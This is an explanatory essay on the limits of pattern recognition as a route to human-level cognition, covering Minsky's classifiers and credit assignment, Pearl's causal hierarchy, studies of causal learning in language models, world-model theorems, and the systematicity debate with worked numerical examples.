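# Limits of pattern recognition as a route to human-level cognition

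## What is pattern recognition, and what else might thinking require?

Pattern recognition means assigning an output to an input because the input statistically resembles past examples. Spam filters and programs that read handwritten digits work this way. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy have disagreed for decades about how much of human thinking this process could produce. Many think it could produce only a part, and that the rest needs explicit rules, a model of cause and effect, or a deliberate search through alternatives. A related claim is that learning systems do well when feedback closely follows their actions and much worse when it comes late.

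### A classifier with two properties

Suppose a program must decide whether an object is a chair or a table from only two facts: whether it is less than 60 centimetres wide, and whether its flat surface is more than 60 centimetres above the floor. The program uses frequencies from past examples (invented here), half of them chairs and half tables. In these examples, 90% of the chairs and 30% of the tables were narrow, while 20% of the chairs (mostly bar stools) and 80% of the tables had high surfaces.

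Now a narrow, high object arrives. If width and height vary independently among chairs, the share of chairs that are both narrow and high is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. For tables the same sum gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that the object is a chair is therefore

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 0.43

and the program answers "table", by a small margin. A narrow, low object would have come out as a chair with a probability of 92%.

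The calculation extends to any number of classes and properties. Each class's score is its overall frequency, multiplied by the frequency within that class of every property the object has, and by one minus the frequency of every property it lacks. The class with the highest score is the best guess. Each property can raise or lower the odds of a class. Narrowness multiplies the odds of "chair" by three (0.9/0.3) and height divides them by four (0.2/0.8), which leaves odds of three to four.

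In 1961 Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* described a classifier of this kind and showed how a machine could learn the numbers from experience. The machine stores a number w for each pairing of a class with a property. When given a narrow chair, it replaces the w for "chair, narrow" with (w + 1)θ, where θ is a factor slightly below one. When given a wide chair, it replaces that w with wθ. Older examples therefore count for less than recent ones. Over many examples the average of w settles at pθ/(1 − θ), where p is the true frequency of the property in the class, so the stored numbers become proportional to the frequencies on average. A smaller θ makes learning faster but the estimates less reliable. For p = 0.9, the estimate is typically off by about 0.02 when θ is 0.99 and by about 0.17 when θ is 0.5.

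How reliable the counts are depends on the training distribution, which is the range of cases a system learned from and how often each occurred. If the program is moved to a bar full of high stools, its 43% figure is wrong, even though nothing inside the program has changed.

In this classifier, a person chose the properties and only the weights were learned from examples, whereas a neural network learns both. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The first layer receives raw input, such as pixel brightness, and each later layer uses the previous layer's outputs as its properties. Training compares the final output with the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Units in the middle layers come to respond to features of the input that help with the final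 decision, without anyone having to name those features in advance.

In 1961, researchers had not yet solved the problem of how a machine might find its own properties. Minsky reported a proposal by Oliver Selfridge, another early researcher, to chain together random picture operations, such as keeping only the edges, keeping only the corners, or counting what remains. The machine would discard chains whose results did not help tell an A from an O, then build new chains that resembled the successful ones. Minsky considered this approach among the most important in the field.

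### Rules that apply whatever the content

Formal reasoning derives conclusions by explicit rules that apply whatever the content, as in logic or algebra. For example, a logician writes "all men are mortal" as "for every x, if x is a man, then x is mortal". "For every" is a quantifier, which specifies how many things the sentence covers (here, all of them), and x is a variable, a placeholder that any name can fill. Given the further premise that Socrates is a man, the reasoner replaces x with "Socrates" to get "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal", and concludes that Socrates is mortal. Neither step requires any other knowledge of Socrates or death. The same steps work for "all borogoves are mimsy", even if the reasoner doesn't know what "borogove" or "mimsy" means.

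A classifier trained on a million records of mortal men would also give the next man a high probability of being mortal, but that probability might fall if his record resembled few of the others. If the premises of the derivation are true, its conclusion holds for every man, however unusual.

The rule, however, can't establish who is a man or whether the general premise is true. Someone has to recognise Socrates as a man before applying the rule, and that seems to involve pattern recognition. So the serious disagreement is about what else thinking requires, and whether a system that starts with only pattern recognition could acquire it.

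### Language models and learning from reward

Much of the recent argument concerns language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the word after "so long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". To produce text, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. Large language models are neural networks with anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train them on hundreds of thousands of questions and answers or other instructions,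 a stage called instruction tuning.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that a good deal of knowledge can help with next-word prediction, even though the task sounds shallow. For example, the best continuation of "the square root of 4 is" is "2". One form of the question about pattern recognition is whether a network that gets such continuations right has learned arithmetic, or only which words tend to follow which.

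Pretraining corrects a network on each prediction it makes, so a text of a thousand words yields roughly a thousand corrections. Reinforcement learning gives less feedback. The learner receives no correct answers, only rewards, which are numbers that measure how well things went, and it has to discover by trial which actions bring more of them. Minsky's simplest case is an animal that turns left or right. Each time it turns right and earns a reward, its probability of turning right moves a fixed fraction of the way towards one. If that fraction is a tenth, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.595. This scheme works because each reward follows a single choice. In chess, one reward at the end of the game follows dozens of choices, some good and some bad, and working out which of them were responsible for the result is called credit assignment.

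### Minsky's five areas

In his paper, Minsky treated pattern recognition and credit assignment as parts of one problem, how to make computers solve difficult problems. He divided that problem into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

Search comes first because, in principle, it is sufficient. If a machine can check a proposed solution, it can try every candidate until one passes. In practice the numbers forbid this: Minsky put the move choices in checkers at some 10^40 and those in chess at some 10^120. The other areas are ways to search less. Pattern recognition sorts problems into kinds, so that the machine applies each method only where it tends to work. Learning steers the search by earlier results. Planning breaks a problem up, and the gain can be enormous: with ten alternatives at each of 20 steps there are 10^20 paths, but four intermediate goals turn this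 into five short searches with 5 × 10^4 trials in all. Induction builds a general description of the environment, from which a machine could work out the likely result of an action that it has never tried. (Later writers would call a description of that kind a causal model.)

Minsky argued that a learning machine needs pattern recognition because without it the machine could use past experience only when a situation recurred exactly, which hardly ever happens in a large search. But he thought the available methods produced the wrong kind of output. A machine that can recognise a chair and a table ought to be able to report that "there is a chair and a table", and a fixed list of properties does this badly. The entries "chair present" and "table present" are the same whether the chair is on the table or the table is on the chair. One can add a property for "chair above table", but then every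 pair of objects needs a property for every relation. With a hundred kinds of object and ten relations, that makes about 100,000 properties for pairs alone.

According to Minsky, describing a scene requires a list of its objects, of any length, and a statement of the relations among them. He described one drawing as a rectangle containing two figures side by side, the left one being a rectangle that contains a circle above a triangle. Because descriptions can nest inside other descriptions, there is no limit to the complexity they can express. He then replaced the particular shapes with numbered places, so that the same expression fitted other drawings with the same arrangement but different parts. These places act as variables, like the x in the logical form of "all men are mortal". They also make it possible to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Anyone who can think one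 of these thoughts can also think the other, which philosophers call systematicity.

Minsky's machine would still use pattern recognition, applying one fixed set of techniques repeatedly, to one part of the picture at a time. He added the ability to attend to a part and to handle structured expressions.

He was more sceptical about learning, and was "not convinced" that what he called incremental or statistical learning should play a central role. He thought that the more intelligent a learner is, the more often it should draw a definite conclusion from a single experience, such as rejecting a hypothesis, whereas a statistical learner only adjusts an average. He also expected that systems modelled on the brain, with little structure built in, would never compete with deliberately designed programs at solving problems.

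That forecast has failed. Jurafsky and Martin call language modelling the new heart of artificial intelligence, and the large models are all neural networks. These networks still get most of what they know from data, through a very large number of small statistical adjustments, which Minsky had expected to survive in future programs "mainly by default". A partial defence of Minsky is that the networks he criticised had randomly wired properties, whereas later ones learn theirs, so his objection to the old machines was sound.

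Minsky's account of credit assignment has lasted much better. He observed that a win at chess results from a vast number of internal decisions. He quoted Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs and doubted that "win, lose or draw" carries enough information for a machine to learn anything in a reasonable time. If a game involves a million decisions, one could give each a millionth of the credit. Minsky agreed that this works where the decisions contribute more or less independently, as the weights in the chair-and-table classifier do, but he added that machines for which it works are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

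Minsky's cautionary example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. The tasks were small, such as combining two stored bits and putting the result in a given place. Whenever a random program succeeded, Friedberg's system raised the chance that each of its instructions would appear again. The system solved some very simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have needed. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because the system rewarded instructions individually even though an instruction is useful only in combination with certain others.

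The remedies he favoured all bring the feedback closer to the decision. One is to set subgoals and reinforce whatever achieved them. Another is to train on problems of gradually increasing difficulty. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a third. At each move, it compared its quick evaluation of the position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and it learned from the difference without waiting for the game to end.

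Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) still start from Minsky's formulation in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They write that most real decision problems take a long time to complete and give late feedback with little information about causes, which makes it hard to tell whether a success was earned or lucky. They distinguish temporal credit, which goes to actions in a sequence, from structural credit, which goes to individual parameters inside a network. They also say that the mathematical nature of credit remains poorly understood. Researchers have since studied the problem in language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on this work from January 2024 to July 2026, and describes its selection as partly a matter of judgement.

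### "Cannot learn" and "learns inefficiently"

The claim that pattern recognition is not enough has two meanings, and people who argue about it often switch between them. One is that a pattern learner cannot acquire some ability, however much data it gets. The other is that it can, but only with far more data or feedback than a person needs.

A small change to the classifier example produces a task that the program clearly cannot learn. Suppose the two properties are two lamps, and the program must decide whether exactly one of them is lit. All four combinations are equally common. Each lamp is lit in half of the cases where the right answer is yes and in half of those where it is no, so neither lamp alone is evidence for either answer. The program's answer is therefore 50% whether it has seen ten examples or ten billion. Minsky made the general point that the networks of his day could weigh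 separate properties but could not extract information that lies only in their combination.

The program can overcome this limit if it has one counter for each combination of lamps, which lets it learn the four cases at once. Minsky called this solution general but trivial, because n properties need 2^n counters. Thirty lamps need more than a billion, and most will stay empty unless the program gets billions of examples. A neural network with a middle layer can do better on the two-lamp task, since one of its units can come to represent "both lit". An impossibility result therefore applies to a particular class of learner with a particular kind of data, and may not hold if either changes.

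The two claims also call for different evidence. Showing that a system cannot learn something requires a proof that no setting of its weights, or no amount of the given kind of data, would produce the ability. Failed experiments don't settle the question, because a larger system might succeed, but a single success refutes the claim. Showing that a system learns inefficiently requires a fair comparison with people, which is harder to make than it seems. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that children learn 7 to 10 words a day on their way to an adult vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need roughly 100,000 years to read that much. The gap is huge, but the model learned a great deal besides vocabulary, and the child could also see, handle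 objects and get responses from people.

People's quick learning doesn't prove that they use a process other than pattern recognition, either. Children's vocabulary sometimes grows faster than they encounter new words. Jurafsky and Martin offer a statistical explanation: each word a child reads also improves the child's grasp of associated words.

How much an inefficiency matters depends on how it grows. A learner that needs a thousand times more examples than a person may still be worth building if examples are easy to get. But if the requirement doubles with each added property, the learner needs about 10^30 counters for a hundred properties, which makes learning impossible in practice.

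## Can a system that only predicts learn what causes what?

In 2015 researchers trained a neural network to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It matched or beat a professional player on 29 of them but did badly on one called Frostbite. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used that failure to argue that people learn mostly by building models of how the world produces what they see, rather than by recognizing patterns. In this view, people use those models to explain events, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan.

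### Frostbite and handwritten characters

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on an active floe adds a piece. The player then has to reach the finished igloo before time runs out, without falling into the water or meeting a bear. The network trained on about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times the professional's two hours of practice, and still scored less than a tenth as much. An improved version reached 83% of the professional's score within about a year, and another reached 96%, but learning was still slow. The 83% version scored 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of Lake's co-authors watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes and beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. The test was informal and both players had a stake in the result, but the gap is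 large.

The speed at which people learn Frostbite matters less than their ability to pursue new goals once they have learned it. Lake and colleagues list goals such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend only narrowly, or touching every floe exactly once. Someone who understands the game can attempt any of these immediately. The network would need retraining for each one, because it had learned which actions lead to points in which situations. A model of the game stays useful when the goal changes, because the floes move the same way whatever the player's goal is.

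A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since the person brings years of experience to the game and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, but they took no position on whether the person's prior knowledge is innate or learned. This limits what the Frostbite comparison can prove, because if people learn most of what they bring to the game, a network with broad earlier training might learn it too. A present-day language model, for instance, has already trained on a lot of text about ice, bears and video games.

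Their other example is handwriting. With 6,000 training images of each digit, the best networks misread only 0.2% of new ones, which is close to human accuracy. But a person who sees a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, draw it, divide it into strokes, and invent further characters in the same style. Lake had already helped to write a program that did much of this. It represents a character as a short procedure for drawing it, built from pen movements and the relations between strokes. Given one image, the program infers a procedure that probably produced that image. It matched people at recognising new characters from one example and beat the neural networks of the time. The program is good evidence that a causal model is useful. However, its designers built in the fact that characters consist of pen strokes, so it doesn't show how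 a system could learn such a model from data.

### Three kinds of question

A trained network is a function that turns an input into an output. A gas company could fit a function from outdoor temperature to gas consumption and forecast tomorrow's demand quite well. But the company could not use it to predict what would happen if half the houses got better insulation, because the function does not represent boilers, walls or thermostats. A model that represents those parts could be used to predict this, even if nobody has ever insulated a house. Such a model is harder to build, however, and might be no better for the daily forecast.

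Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, turned this contrast into a claim about what data can establish. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- **Association** concerns what one observation suggests about another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x.
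- **Intervention** concerns the result of an action, such as doubling a price. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we make x happen. Past sales can mislead here, because the price may have risen before for reasons that also affected demand.
- **Counterfactuals** concern what would have happened otherwise. Someone who took an aspirin and lost a headache may wonder whether the aspirin was responsible.

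According to Pearl, information from one level cannot settle questions at a higher one. He placed deep learning at the level of association, along with textbook curve-fitting, and argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at that level, however sophisticated the property is.

A small example shows the gap between association and intervention. Suppose a barometer falls on half of all days, and storms follow 80% of the falls and 20% of the other days. One explanation is that the falling needle causes storms. Another is that low air pressure, which occurs on half of all days, makes the needle fall on exactly those days and raises the chance of a storm from 20% to 80%. Both explanations predict the same records.

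| | The needle causes storms | Air pressure drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Needle falls, storm follows | 40% of days | 40% of days |
| Needle falls, no storm | 10% | 10% |
| No fall, storm | 10% | 10% |
| No fall, no storm | 40% | 40% |
| Storms if someone forces the needle down every day | 80% | 50% |

The last row differs because forcing the needle down doesn't change the air pressure. If pressure is the cause, it stays low on half the days and normal on the rest, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

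Because the records are the same in both worlds, any learner that receives only these records will give the same answer in both (or the same spread of answers, if it guesses), so it can't be reliably right in both. More days of data or a larger network would not help. The records do narrow the answer down a little. Forcing the needle down changes nothing on days when it falls anyway, and days with both a falling needle and a storm make up 40% of all days. On the remaining half of days, forcing the needle down might bring a storm every time or never, so the true figure is between 40% and 90%.

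An assumption about causes can close the gap. Suppose the records include air pressure, and that the barometer occasionally misreads, so that a few falls occur at normal pressure. If pressure is the only thing that affects both the needle and the weather, Pearl gives the formula

P(storm | do(fall)) = Σ P(storm | fall, z) × P(z)

where z runs over the possible pressures. If storms follow 80% of the falls at low pressure and 20% of those at normal pressure, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%, and nobody has had to touch the needle. But the learner has to get the assumption from somewhere, and Pearl notes that in a case like this the data can neither confirm nor refute it.

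Experiments are similarly limited in what they can show about counterfactuals. Suppose half of the treated patients in a drug trial recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The drug may do nothing, or half of all patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. Without the drug, a treated patient who recovered would still have recovered in the first case but would have stayed ill in the second. Repeating the trial can't distinguish the two cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated.

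### Text that reports experiments

The barometer proof is sound, but it applies only to a learner that just watches and has no other information about causes. It doesn't apply to a robot that can push the needle. Language models may also be an exception, because people write about what happened when they intervened. A sentence such as "I held the needle down all week and the sky stayed clear" reports an intervention, and a system can learn from it just by predicting its next word.

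A system can learn what causes what from text that states it, which Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call a loophole in the theorem behind Pearl's hierarchy. Their example is a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth probably explains. In their simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if one coin lands heads, and wins many prizes if another does. Poor countries do neither. Every heavy chocolate eater is therefore rich, so half of them win many prizes. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter of all countries would win many prizes, the same share as before. A learner can't work out that result from figures for chocolate and prizes alone, but it can if it also has an article explaining that wealth is behind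 both.

Zečević and colleagues nevertheless think that language models "are not causal". They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. The model would then be repeating other people's causal claims, false ones as readily as true ones.

Their experiments give mixed support. They asked several models 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right, and 100% when the prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-4 got all 20 right without examples. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-4 got 92% right and GPT-3 got 61%. The researchers warn that GPT-4 may have been trained on their questions, because an earlier version of the paper was already public. They add that worked examples can show a model what form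 the answer should take, and that always answering "yes" would have scored 75% on the causal chain questions.

Zečević and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and it answered all six correctly. These answers are harder to explain as repetition, because GPT-4 could not have read what a Blaong causes in its training text. It might have learned the general pattern of such arguments from text, but that would already be more than repeating causal facts. The conjecture remains untested, since a proof would require tracing each correct answer to its source in the training data, which Zečević and colleagues consider infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult". The weak scores come from models from 2023 and earlier, so they are little evidence about current ones.

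*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a passive learner can pick up a method for discovering causes. The researchers built small systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn and used the results to choose the best action for raising a particular variable. A neural network learned only to imitate the expert's actions. In all the systems it trained on, D had no direct or indirect influence on E. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D.

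The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any of four simpler ones, including two that relied on correlations. It could not have memorised that D affects E, because that had never been true in training. It had learned to experiment and use the results. In further tests with ten variables, only five of them relevant, it experimented correctly on combinations that it had never seen an expert investigate. Follow-up experiments confirmed that it had to act at test time rather than only watch.

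Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues closely resembles the barometer problem. In the training data, the object that earned a reward always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the observations didn't show which property mattered. Some networks also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned shape. When the researchers later separated the three properties, those networks tended to choose the object with the unusual shape. Networks trained on explanations about colour or texture tended to choose the object that stood out in that property instead.

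The researchers then gave a similar task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned the reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the answer was always one of two properties. Chinchilla could still identify the third when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This counts against a strict version of the parrot conjecture, although Chinchilla's training text had already covered colour, shape and texture.

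Lampinen and colleagues answer Pearl by pointing out that experimental data don't become observational when someone reads about them in a paper. They note that their systems had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and they expect learners that act during training to develop more robust strategies. Their networks also copied a near-perfect experimenter, whereas much writing about causes is wrong.

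### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assumed that an agent already copes well when its environment changes, and worked backwards to what it must have learned.

The barometer illustrates the idea of their proof. A farmer should cover the hay whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 40%. Someone now forces the needle down, and also prevents the storm with probability q. The farmer knows both facts but can't see the weather. If p is the probability of a storm when the needle is forced down and nothing else is done, the chance of a storm is now (1 − q) × p. We can recover p, a causal fact, from the farmer's decisions alone by raising q from zero and noting where a perfect farmer stops covering the hay. If that happens at q = 0.5, p is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the needle causes storms. If it happens at q = 0.2, p is 0.5.

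Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of causes. They consider changes that include forcing a variable to a value, shifting its value, and random mixtures of such interventions. If an agent makes the best decision under every such change, its decisions determine the complete causal structure behind its payoff, including links between variables that it never observes. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

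The assumptions are strong. The agent has to cope with interventions on all the variables in its environment, which no one could expect of a person. Its decision must not affect the environment, as the farmer's doesn't affect the weather, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this condition. The theorem doesn't hold in a few finely balanced environments. It also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data can't distinguish two causal structures, the agent can't learn which one is right, and some change in the environment will make it fail. A system that has only the barometer records therefore cannot be robust, which is consistent with Pearl's argument.

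Networks trained on prediction alone sometimes learn more than surface statistics. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which a network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from records of play. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. Othello is a favourable case because every record lists actions with fixed consequences.

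*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It was partly a response to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. A world model here means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

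Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with some unknown probability. We give the robot a choice of two goals over 100 pushes: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. A competent robot pursues the likelier goal, and its first action can show which one it chose. We then vary the threshold of 60 to find where the robot switches goals, and from that point we can estimate roughly how often a push opens the door. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the goals are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise, but using a longer series of pushes improves it.

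In the theorem, n is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far it falls below the best possible chance of success: with δ = 0.5, it achieves at least half of that chance on every goal. The estimate recovered from its behaviour then satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door that opens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.32 with 11 subgoals, 0.10 with 101 and 0.03 with 1,001. So an agent that can pursue long goals must have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails. But it can still know little about rare events, because the error can be large relative to a small P.

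The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at reaching single-step goals while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, it needs to know that pushing a door works better than pulling it, but not how often either works. An agent needs a model when its goals take several steps.

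The researchers also tried the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 situations and five possible actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the formula predicts.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of situations, fixed probabilities and no hidden information, conditions that few real problems meet. It also establishes less about causes than the earlier result. An agent that can predict how the needle and the weather will change together after each of its own actions can plan without knowing whether the needle moves the weather. It would need that knowledge if somebody else began to tamper with the barometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments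 requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

This kind of model also differs from the kind Lake and his co-authors had in mind. The proof shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. Nobody could build such a table for the real world, which is a reason to expect capable agents to store the information more compactly, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

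Since a general agent must learn a world model, Richens and colleagues see a case for explicitly building one into the agent, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. They expect such designs to need less data and to make planning and inspection easier. But the theorem holds for every architecture, so it doesn't rule out systems without a separate world model, such as language models. If such a system could handle new goals over many steps, it would also have learned a world model.

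## Can a network trained on examples learn rules that hold for every case?

Someone who understands "copy this word" can copy any word, including one made up a minute ago. Abilities like this cover every case of a certain kind, whatever the content. Since the 1980s, they have been the main evidence that thinking needs rules as well as learned associations. Critics of neural networks argued that networks cannot represent a thought as an arrangement of parts. They argued separately that training on examples cannot teach networks a rule that applies beyond those examples.

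### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made the first claim. Their target was connectionism, the theory that networks of simple units explain the mind. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's grasp of language is systematic. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.
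2. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so thought must be systematic too.
3. To think a thought is to have a mental representation of it. Connectionists agree with this.
4. The best explanation of systematic thought is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means roughly the same in both.
5. Representations in connectionist networks have no such parts.

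Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, though a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

A symbol system can infer A from "A and B" with one rule: whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, write P. The same rule infers C from "C and D", because every such expression literally contains its parts. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, one node stands for "A and B" and excites another node that stands for A. The first node has no parts corresponding to A and B, even though its label does. Inferring C from "C and D" takes another pair of nodes and another connection, and a network could easily have one connection without the other. Similarly, a network can understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but it could just as well understand only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this would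 make it an accident that people who understand one always understand the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered fixing this by giving the network features such as "John-as-subject" and "Mary-as-object". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features would separate the two, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. "John-as-subject" would also have no more in common with "John-as-object" than with "has a handle".

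The first premise is hard to deny for simple sentences. The fourth is weaker because it depends on there being no other explanation "on offer", as Fodor and Pylyshyn put it. But the first serious reply was to the fifth premise.

### Binding by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1990) showed how a network's activity could represent an arrangement of parts. The activity of a group of units is a list of numbers, or vector. If (2, 1) represents John and (1, 3) represents Mary, a network could represent both by adding the vectors, which gives (3, 4). But the sum is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

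Smolensky solves this by giving each role a vector too, and multiplying before adding. Let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved one (1, −1). The tensor product of two vectors consists of every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. For John as the lover, the first row is 2 × 1 and 2 × 1, and the second row is 1 × 1 and 1 × 1.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
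| Mary as loved | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| **"John loves Mary" (sum)** | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Mary as lover | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| John as loved | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **"Mary loves John" (sum)** | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The two thoughts now have different representations, and a simple calculation recovers who is who. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", multiply each row by the lover's vector, add, and halve the result. The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and (2, 1) is John. Using (1, −1) in the same way gives (1, 3), which is Mary. (The verb would be a third filler with its own role.)

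This answers the objection about "John-as-subject". The same vector for John goes into both sentences, so any network that can build one sentence's representation can build the other's. No unit is reserved for John or for the lover, since all four numbers in the sum depend on both people. However, the representations grow quickly. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size by ten unless the designer compresses the result.

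Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a network of this kind only implements a symbol system. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes their challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate if it can't explain systematic thought, and it is not an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematic thought by implementing one. Smolensky wanted to avoid both outcomes. He thought networks that merely implemented symbolic programs would be as brittle as those programs. In his proposal, the representation has symbolic structure, but the network processes it by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel rather than applying one rule after another.

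The dilemma matters more for deciding which theory of the mind is right than for deciding whether pattern learners can acquire rules, because a network that learned to implement a symbol system would have acquired rules. But Smolensky had designed his representations by hand, and he thought the learning methods of 1990 were probably too weak for a network to find them on its own.

### The network that could copy only even numbers

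In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus examined whether training can produce a rule. He trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had ten hidden units, plus one input unit and one output unit for each digit. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy them. Another was trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When Marcus gave it 1111111111, its output was 1111111110. He varied the number of hidden units and layers, the learning rate and the order of the examples, but the network still failed on odd numbers.

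The reason lies in the formula that adjusts the weights. For the connection from a unit a to an output unit j, it is

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of j × activity of a

where

error signal of j = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The last input unit has an activity of zero for every even number, so training on even numbers leaves its outgoing weights at their random starting values. The last output unit learns to output 0 because its target is always 0. The other nine output units learn to copy their inputs, but this doesn't affect the last one, because the formula for updating its weights doesn't include the other outputs. Marcus describes such a network as a set of independent classifiers, each solving a separate problem.

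Marcus did not call the network's answer wrong, because "copy the number" and "copy the first nine digits, then write 0" fit all 512 training examples equally well. But in his informal tests, people preferred the first rule. The experiment therefore shows that these networks generalise differently from people, which matters if they are meant to be models of people.

Marcus defined the limit in terms of a training space. An input lies inside this space if each of its feature values occurred in training, even if the combination is new. For a network trained only on even binary numbers, every odd number lies outside because no training number ended in 1. He found the same failure to generalize in a network that read sentences word by word. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it could not complete "a blicket is a". Each word had its own unit, and the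 unit for "blicket" had never been active during training. By the same reasoning, a network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would fail on a thousandth that was absent from training.

One objection is that people have far more experience than a small network. Marcus tested a version of this by first training a network to copy all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers, so that it had experience of a 1 in every position. He then trained it to reverse strings, using only even numbers. It still did not reverse odd ones, so its experience with a final 1 in copying did not carry over to reversing.

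One of his other examples is less convincing. A network trained on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan was then given the new verb in "John blickets". It predicted Mary and Susan about equally. After more training on "John blickets Susan", it predicted Susan more and Mary less, whereas a person would, if anything, become more willing to accept "John blickets Mary" as good English. But the network's task was to predict the next word, and Susan had become more likely than Mary, even though either name would be grammatical.

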